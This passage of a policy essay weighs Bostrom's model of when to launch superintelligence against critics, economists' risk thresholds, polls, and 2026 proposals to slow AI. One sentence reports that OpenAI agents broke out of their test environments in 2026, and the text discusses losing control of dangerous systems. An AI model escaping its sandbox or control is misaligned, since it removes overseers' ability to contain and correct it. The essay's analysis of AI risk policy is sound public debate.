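The optimal wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that they do better to launch while more of them are still alive. If people run the model again a year later, the remaining wait is exactly a year shorter, provided safety research has kept lowering the risk. One reader had worried that the waiting time would stay the same each year, so nobody would ever launch.

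These results change a lot if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, so that a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year of waiting. A 1,400-year life is then worth 33 years of present life, and a 40-year life is worth 18. In the now-or-never comparison, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best wait rises from 8.8 years to 15.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

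A better life after launch shortens the best wait, but only up to a point. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with the same discount rate, the best wait is 11.3 years if life stays as good as it is now and 6.7 years if it becomes twice as good. Even if life became infinitely good, the best wait would still be 3.6 years, because people need to survive the launch to enjoy it.

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, in line with surveys in health economics. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, his middle setting lowers the now-or-never threshold from 72% to 61%. This change is fairly small, but other assumptions about the value of extra benefits can produce much larger ones.

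### Speeding up first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In this version of the model, the best pause at that point often lasts months or a few years.

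If someone could also choose how soon developers build the system, speeding them up would often be best. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, developers would otherwise have had the system after five years, but the best plan launches it after 1.3 years, including any pause.

This is close to the opposite of a general slowdown. The spillover from a ban delays near-frontier work, which Bostrom would often hurry through so that people have more time with the finished system. But his plan works only if developers can stop and study a very dangerous system without losing control of it. In 2026, OpenAI agents much weaker than the systems he has in mind broke out of their test environments. The plan also needs someone who can enforce the late pause. He notes that leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals, which leaves them little time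 to pause on their own. If nobody can arrange a pause at the end, finishing the system sooner is much less attractive.

Bostrom's model also gives a reason for keeping near-frontier AI while delaying superintelligence. If medicine improves during the delay, it makes sense to wait longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year and no discounting, raising the average remaining life from 40 years to 60 would lengthen the best wait before launching superintelligence from 8.8 years to 14.7. In a more dramatic example, Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, in which case it might make sense to wait 50 years. A ban that also delayed the medical advances would make people worse off while they waited.

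He doubts that near-frontier AI would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach most of the world. If mortality changes sharply around the time AI reaches this level, he thinks it is more likely to rise, through new biological weapons, drone swarms or a major war. In his model, this is a reason to launch superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. A supporter of a slowdown could instead see it as a reason to slow near-frontier progress, which would delay those dangers as well.

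### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause might be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. One reader replied that this would have been a fair criticism of a pause in 2023 but is less convincing in 2026. Rules could also add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real danger. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less openness and more interest in destructive uses. Enforcing a strict ban might require a powerful system of control that governments could later abuse.

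He worries particularly that a temporary pause could become permanent. People put off unpleasant things when the moment arrives, like a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. A government could likewise decide every year to put off the risk for another year. The people deciding may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even though others are dying.

Bostrom thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when a leading developer pauses while it is ahead, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, especially if it came from a political movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced treaty carries the greatest risk of permanence, because nobody could continue. The Sanders and Casar bill would make its ban permanent from the start. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions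 for lifting the ban, which Bostrom thinks may be better in theory, but he expects such conditions to be hard to write precisely.

His results could help people judge laws that slow AI as a side effect, though he doesn't claim that they settle any policy question. He mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and employment rules that make it harder to replace workers. Governments may adopt these for different reasons, but whether a slowdown is good or bad should still influence the decision.

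### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom finds the argument reckless. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to make people care about them. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving them for later. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown the conclusion while policymakers take it literally, a prospect that he says "gives me nightmares". In replies to readers, Bostrom has said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it is worth working out because it is one part of a more plausible view.

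Haggstrom also points out that many existing people want humanity to continue, as well as wanting long and pleasant lives for themselves. Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other, but only among those alive now. He argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

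Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, and that there is no discounting. The best launch date for existing people is after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

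Consent is another problem. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would go too far, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He expects most people to reject it, and he considers it paternalistic to impose it on them because a calculation shows that they would benefit. His example is a launch with a 95% risk, which is optimal in the simplest version of Bostrom's model only if safety research reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. Haggstrom's objection doesn't depend on such an extreme case, since people could reasonably refuse a 32% risk too.

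Other readers objected that the model treats a risk to everybody like a risk to one patient. One imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long, yet hardly anyone would accept the deal. The reader considered Bostrom's gamble even worse, because the surviving 3% in the imagined deal could at least have children. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the imagined deal would produce extremely unequal outcomes.

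Both replies are reasonable, but neither accounts for the extra harm of extinction, which is where the comparison with surgery is weakest. A patient's family and country survive a failed operation, but if the launch of superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to carry on what people cared about.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. If only a tenth of people received the treatments for ageing and the rest still lived another 40 years, the now-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to 77%. It would fall to 25% if only one person in a hundred received them. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch were bad enough to cancel out 1,400 good years, the threshold would be 49%.

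Other people would gain more than average from an early launch. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should launch at once, while someone with 60 years left should wait 14.7 years. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to people who are badly off, it should launch sooner, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This is a serious problem for healthy people who readily recommend waiting.

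### Why economists get a much lower figure

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans and takes over the main decisions in society. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and humanity survives indefinitely if there is no takeover. If there is one, consumption grows by 30% a year when the AI shares human goals, but everyone dies immediately when it doesn't.

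In their baseline, the planner accepts this only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The discount rate is 3%, the same as Bostrom's middle setting, so discounting can't explain the difference. The most important assumption concerns how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. Growiec and Prettner use the function

u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption and θ measures aversion to risk. When θ is 1.5, going from 100 units of consumption to 10,000 raises u from 1.8 to 1.98, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 2. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of C, and u can keep rising forever.

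| Aversion to risk (θ) | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

These figures also depend on how rich people are to begin with. Growiec and Prettner describe C as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. The last three thresholds in the table all imply that people already consume about 47,000 times this minimum. If someone consumes $47,000 a year, the minimum would be about a dollar a year.

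With consumption at 47,000 times the minimum and a θ of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited wealth from the first day would raise the acceptable risk to only about 0.36%. If people consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same formulas would give a threshold of 6.2%. The planner would still be far more cautious than Bostrom's average person, but the 0.28% threshold is low largely because consumption is set so far above the minimum.

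| Assumption | Bostrom's now-or-never model | Growiec and Prettner's baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens without the AI | Existing people die after 40 more years on average | Humanity survives and slowly gets richer |
| What people gain if it goes well | 1,360 more years of life | Much faster growth in consumption |
| Value of additional gains | Each year is worth as much as the last | Extra consumption soon adds almost nothing |
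| Discount rate | None | 3% |
| Highest acceptable risk | 97% | 0.28% |

The two thresholds nearly match if Bostrom's model uses a 3% discount rate, which gives 44%, and the planner's uses a θ of 1, which gives 45%. This is partly a coincidence, because one model counts years of life and the other counts consumption. But defensible choices of these two parameters can move the threshold from almost certain death to a fraction of a percent.

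The planner's calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing deaths from disease or old age. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI would be a better gamble under any of their settings if it reduced mortality. Bostrom cites a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which lower mortality greatly increases the risk people should tolerate. Someone who is already rich may gain little from more consumption but still strongly want to live longer.

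On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner suggest that societies may have good reason to fear a risk of extinction more than an equal risk of individual death. People can partly make up for their own deaths by having children who survive them, but extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner also worry that a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks may end up deciding for everyone.

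The main recommendation is to spend more on safety research. Even with a θ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If people can make superintelligence safe by paying for research, they don't need to give up near-frontier AI. A general slowdown becomes more attractive if more spending can't make superintelligence safe quickly enough.

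### People who do not yet exist

An impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in future, can justify far longer delays. Bostrom argued this in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste". In his current summary of the argument, even a very long delay in technology can in theory be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

If humanity could last another million years, and each year is equally valuable, a five-year delay wastes at most five of those years. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 0.0005 percentage points, or one in 200,000. If humanity could last only another thousand years, the reduction would have to exceed 0.5 percentage points.

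Some people reject this appeal to the distant future. One reader who defended Bostrom's new paper argued that speculation about what might happen in millions of years should not make the billions of people alive today, or soon to be born, count for almost nothing. This objection has some force against a slowdown in particular, because the deaths from a delay would happen soon, while nobody knows whether the delay would change humanity's long-term prospects.

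Critics and defenders of the paper also disagree about how much ordinary people care about future generations. Defenders cite falling birth rates and large government debts as signs that people care little. Critics answer that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years for nuclear waste. The evidence on both sides suggests that most people care somewhat about the future, though much less than they care about people they know. The earlier example suggests that even this limited concern might justify waiting about 13 years longer.

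The impersonal view doesn't always favour delay. While humanity waits, it still faces nuclear war, pandemics and other risks that superintelligence might help to reduce. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which it is best to launch when the rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk of disaster from other causes. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth could shorten a dangerous period in which people can build weapons that destroy the world but are not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Supporters of a slowdown would have to show that this period would be safer if AI came later rather than sooner.

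### How much risk a general slowdown would have to remove

The benefits in all these models come from superintelligence or something close to it. The spillover from a ban delays only the benefits of near-frontier AI, so a 1,400-year life does not belong in the calculation.

A rough calculation, which comes from none of these papers, gives a better idea of the spillover. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, and the world has about 8.2 billion people. Suppose that near-frontier AI would prevent a share s of deaths, and that a ban delays this by d years. The delay costs s × d × 62 million lives. A catastrophe would kill 8.2 billion people, so the number of lives saved equals the number lost when the catastrophe probability falls by

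(s × d × 62 million)/8.2 billion

| Share of deaths near-frontier AI would prevent | Lives lost in a five-year delay | Break-even fall in catastrophe probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.1 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10% | 31 million | 0.4 percentage points |
| 100% | 310 million | 3.8 percentage points |

The last row is an upper limit, since AI that could prevent every death would almost certainly be superintelligent. The other rows are probably also too high for most treatments. They assume that near-frontier AI would immediately start saving this many lives and that a five-year delay in AI would delay every treatment by five years. Laboratory work that AI can't speed up would make the actual delay shorter.

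Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% would need the delay to remove one twenty-fifth of the risk to break even in the second row. Growiec and Prettner list a much lower figure, 0.38%, for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Anyone who accepts that figure would need the delay to remove the entire risk.

The fall in risk also has to come from the spillover itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban affecting only superintelligence would lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a broader ban would lower it by 5.2. The broader ban looks well worthwhile as a whole, but its extra 0.2 points would not make up for a five-year delay in treatments that prevent 10% of deaths. People who want a slowdown for its own sake can count only those 0.2 points, while people who would accept the spillover only because they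 can't get a narrower ban can count the full 5.2.

### What the break-even leaves out

Counting every death equally favours the critics of a delay. Many of the people whom better medicine would save are old or very ill, whereas a catastrophe would also kill children and healthy adults. If the people saved by near-frontier AI would live another 10 years on average, and the victims of a catastrophe would have lived another 40, the break-even in the second row falls from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.1. The break-even would rise if better medicine mostly saved young children.

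The calculation also ignores income. Suppose a slowdown makes everyone 2% poorer for five years, a total loss of a tenth of a year's income. If people value their lives at 100 times their yearly income, the fall in catastrophe probability has to be 0.1 percentage points larger to make up for the loss. These figures are invented, but they suggest that slower growth could matter as much as slower medical progress, particularly for poor families, who have less to spare.

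A catastrophe would also prevent future people from existing, and if they count, a much smaller reduction in its probability would justify the delay. Even on a person-affecting view, which leaves those people out, near-frontier AI could kill people by helping terrorists or starting a war. The deaths prevented by delaying those dangers count in favor of delay, along with the lower probability of catastrophe.

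The greatest doubt is whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. Gan's model of pauses gives reductions well above these break-evens, but it assumes that safety research is productive. If companies sell the spare computing power, or development moves to a less careful country, the probability of catastrophe could stay the same or rise. Suppose a delay has a 50% chance of lowering that probability by 2 percentage points and a 30% chance of raising it by 2. On average, it lowers the risk by 0.4 points, just enough to break even in the second row. If the chance of raising it were 40%, the delay would not break even, although it would still be more likely to help than harm.

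## Deterrence through a vague ban compared with an openly declared slowdown

If slower progress in general AI would be good, governments could bring it about indirectly, by banning superintelligence so vaguely that cautious developers stay well below the limit. They could also openly declare that they want to slow AI and write rules to do so. The indirect route may seem easier, because a ban on superintelligence attracts people who would never vote for a slowdown. But a vague law mostly slows the people who fear it most, and they may not be doing the most dangerous work.

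### Who would stop work

No country has enforced a ban on superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond. Dividing the gain from a project by the possible loss gives a rough idea. The same rule made 2% the limit for the hypothetical $100 billion company.

Under a clear law, courts are very unlikely to rule against lawful projects and very likely to rule against unlawful ones. A vague law moves both probabilities towards the middle. Lawyers can't promise a hospital that its software is legal or be sure that a reckless start-up's model is illegal. The figures in the table are invented.

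| Project | Gain | Possible loss | Highest chance worth accepting | Chance under a clear law | Chance under a vague law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital adopting an AI assistant | $2 million | $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.01% (goes ahead) | 1% (stops) |
| Large company training an ordinary new model | $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% | 1% (goes ahead) | 10% (stops) |
| Start-up trying to build superintelligence | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% | 90% (stops) | 40% (goes ahead) |

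In this example the vague law stops everyone except the start-up, which is the only one the clear law stops. The hospital gives up first because it has a lot to lose and little to gain. A harsher court could stop the start-up too, but the hospital would have stopped long before. Larger fines wouldn't help much, since a company can't lose more than it owns.

A founder may be willing to risk his investors' money but not 20 years in prison. But if the law punishes only recklessness, as the Sanders and Casar bill reportedly does, hospital managers who buy a widely sold product have little to fear personally.

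The leading developers also have far more to lose than a start-up, so a vague ban might well slow them. They have already accepted restrictions from officials. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. But in both cases officials made a decision about a specific model, so hospitals did not have to guess whether the restrictions applied to them.

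If fear of the law mainly deters hospitals, universities and safety researchers, it delays protections more than dangers. This lengthens the period without protection, which would defeat the main reason for wanting a slowdown.

Governments also can't control how large a chilling effect is. A single acquittal could quickly end it, while a conviction could extend it to work that nobody meant to discourage. In the United States, courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, as the Supreme Court did with part of a federal sentencing law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A court might therefore strike down a ban that relied on vagueness the first time it was seriously challenged.

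### Whether vagueness closes loopholes

Supporters of a broad deterrent can reply that precise rules help bold developers too. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a company can stop just below it and put its effort into better algorithms. It can't plan in the same way around a law against any attempt to build superintelligence.

Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, made a related argument in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark used the example of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused babies to be born with missing or damaged limbs. He said a law against medicines that damage limbs would have been foolish, because the next medicine might damage the kidneys instead.

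But a rule can be broad without being vague. Tegmark wants companies to convince independent experts before release that a powerful model won't, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He doesn't want lawmakers to define superintelligence. His rule would cover dangers nobody has thought to list, and a hospital that bought an approved model would know it was legal. Companies would still lose time gathering evidence, but everyone could see the delay and argue about it.

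Ball doubts that such a regulator would stay focused on catastrophes. He imagines a future model, GPT-7, that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science and is better than any human at legal reasoning and coding. He thinks it could exist by about 2030 without being dangerous, but that a law against superintelligence would probably ban it. He would expect all nine Supreme Court justices, if asked, to vote that GPT-7 would not take over the world, but a board that included union representatives might block it because it threatened jobs.

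Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He had talked to many of the first signers of the Statement on Superintelligence and found that they had very different reasons for signing. Military figures feared losing control of AI, while Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would end up dependent on handouts. Tegmark would start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government.

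A licensing system might slow useful AI as much as a vague ban would, though someone who wants a general slowdown may not mind. But unlike a vague ban, licensing requires a regulator that rejects a model to give reasons, which the company can challenge in court and legislators can overrule.

Ball's more basic objection is that nobody knows what to test. Aviation regulators check things like the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking manufacturers to prove that a plane will never crash. No comparable list of checks exists for a general AI model. A regulator that had to improvise its tests could leave companies almost as uncertain as a vague law would, at least for the first few years.

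### What the polls asked

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the ban. Its signatories can hardly deny that slowing ordinary AI also needs public support.

The best evidence comes from the poll that FLI released with the Statement. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. The description of "superhuman AI" was close to the strict definition of superintelligence. "Expert-level AI" would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, including diagnosing and treating patients.

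| Answer | Superhuman AI | Expert-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% | 17% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 34% | 40% |
| Total of these two answers | 64% | 57% |
| Medical benefits are a good reason to develop it | 58% | 83% |

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that almost half of the 64% who support a ban want it to be permanent rather than conditional. The publicity for the Statement hides this important difference.

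Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and that 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The poll's headline result is also 64%, but it comes from a different question. FLI's campaign denies wanting to slow AI down, yet more people in its poll supported slow development than supported holding back superhuman AI.

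This survey result is fairly good evidence that the public would accept an open slowdown, but the question's wording makes it hard to interpret. Someone who answers yes to "slow, heavily regulated" may care about the regulation and not the speed. Respondents could support several approaches at once, and about as many wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals as chose "slow, heavily regulated".

Bryson Gillette's published results don't include a question about whether people would accept later cures in exchange for lower risk. Respondents rated benefits and risks separately. The closest results are for expert-level AI, where 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, but 57% still wanted developers to stop, either permanently or until it was safe. So many people would probably accept some delay to medicine. But nobody told respondents how long the delay might last or how many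 patients might die during it, and their answers could change a lot if they knew.

Hardin quotes Tegmark as claiming that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll doesn't support that claim. The number appears to come from subtracting the 5% who support fast, unregulated development from 100%. However, Bryson Gillette counts 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, meaning they want companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95% must include most of that 16%.

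Other polls find support for regulation, which does not necessarily mean support for slower progress. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Steven Kull, director of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, concluded after its 2025 survey that Americans are wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI.

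### The patients who would wait

Majority support would not settle the matter for people who are seriously ill. Most voters are healthy enough to wait a few years for better medicine, but some patients aren't. No government can ask each patient for permission, and most laws burden somebody who voted against them. But patients who know about a slowdown can lobby for exemptions like the medical ones in MIRI's draft agreement, or for more clinical trial funding while AI progress is slow.

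The chilling effect of a vague ban is much harder to challenge than an openly declared slowdown. If a hospital quietly drops a plan to buy an AI assistant on its lawyers' advice, its patients have no decision to appeal and may never find out that there was a plan.

An advocate of an open slowdown could give patients an estimate of how long it would delay treatments. For instance, if half of the work behind a treatment is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, a two-year slowdown in AI might delay the treatment by about 11 months. The estimate may be badly wrong, but critics can challenge its assumptions and voters can decide whether the wait is worth it.

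Supporters of a vague ban might reply that every law has side effects, and that voters accept them when they elect the lawmakers who pass it. This is reasonable when the side effects are known, but not if the sponsors told voters that useful AI would carry on as before.

### The charge of bad faith

The charge of bad faith applies only to someone who promises that useful AI will continue while hoping that it won't. Tegmark does make this promise. In the debate he described a future of "full steam ahead with ever-better AI tools", and gave AlphaFold and self-driving cars as examples. He would rather wait 20 years for safe superintelligence and use controllable tools until then. Nothing he said in the debate suggests that he secretly hopes a ban would slow those tools as well.

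When he called vagueness "not a bug, but a feature", he was talking about the one-sentence Statement, which doesn't make anything illegal. He expected experts to write a precise law later. He compared this to the ban on child pornography, where people agreed that they wanted a law before working out how to define a child. Unlike a vague criminal law, a vague petition can build support without frightening a hospital.

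The Statement still attracted suspicion. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser to Trump, called it a "Stop AI" letter. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought the demand for public buy-in looked like an excuse to "stomp on" AI in general, since few technologies have ever had such buy-in. Ball worried about the safety condition because he couldn't see how existing research could continue until someone had proved superintelligence safe. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence.

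Some of this suspicion goes back to FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says the letter was unmistakably a call to slow down. He declined to sign it but was at first glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about future AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

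He signed the 2025 Statement because he considers it much narrower. On his reading, it would stop only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He adds that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This was a good answer to Krishnan in 2025, but it is weaker now that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, since a ban could soon affect their main projects.

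The history of the two documents gives supporters some reason to avoid the word "slowdown". But critics attacked the 2025 Statement as an attempt to stop AI even though it avoided the word. A supporter who wants a general slowdown but denies it faces the same criticism, and in that case the criticism is correct.

### Three open proposals

Several groups called for slower progress openly in 2026, and none of them relied on developers' fear of an unclear law.

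The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July. Axios' *First look* describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly, and would publish nearly everything about their work except the model weights so that outsiders could check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

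"We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, arguing that people have to avoid the risks of AI if they want to enjoy the growth. Even under the plan, his group expects enough progress that most Americans would no longer need to work by the mid-2030s. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, worried that the plan would delay useful inventions for no reason if the danger of superintelligence is overstated.

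On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They write that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. They don't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities*). According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. This support is easier to understand because the signatories ask only for the ability to slow down and don't say when to use it.

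In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying directly that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on much stronger models could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants society to have more time to debate how to use AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows what such a delay can mean to a patient.

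| Proposal | Aim | Instrument | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Delay superintelligence until 2040 | Verified agreement between the United States and China, with open research | A long wait for superintelligence, though Kokotajlo still expects growth and abundance |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Make it possible to slow AI development | International work on technical and governance tools | Little until a government uses the tools |
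| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Gain perhaps a year or two for safety work | Evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democracies, then worldwide | Slower gains in capability, but no loss of commercial advantage if companies coordinate |

These are three delays of different lengths, and someone who supports Amodei's year or two has not agreed to wait until 2040. Under a vague ban, nobody could know which delay they were voting for.

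### How much slowing Amodei now proposes

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* adds that the legislation could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

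Olle Häggström, who also criticised Bostrom's calculation, found the 14 days extremely inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate a self-improving AI from a catastrophically dangerous one. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, less than three months. Under the proposed law, six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would probably be shorter, since companies could keep doing research with their older models during each wait.

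Amodei also rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to stay ahead of authoritarian states, values the benefits of AI and thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can do this safely, and wishes he would say whether he would support a pause that included every country. When a proposal is made openly, critics can at least see which important questions it leaves unanswered.

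Openness hasn't protected Amodei from accusations of bad faith either. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, in a section that also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

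Evaluators with full access to a company could check such claims. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but thinks neither has given them the access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property. He also worries that xAI or Meta could satisfy a requirement for risk reports on paper without becoming any safer. So precise, open rules can also burden the developers who take them seriously the most, though a hospital would at least know that a rule about frontier training didn't apply to it.

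Governments have not welcomed the proposals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the accusation has some basis.

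Casar answered the second essay by promoting his and Sanders's bill again. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," he wrote. But their bill would need to pass the same Congress as an open slowdown, and get past a president who has promised to encourage superintelligence. A vaguely worded ban would face the same opposition, so hiding the wider aim gains its supporters very little.
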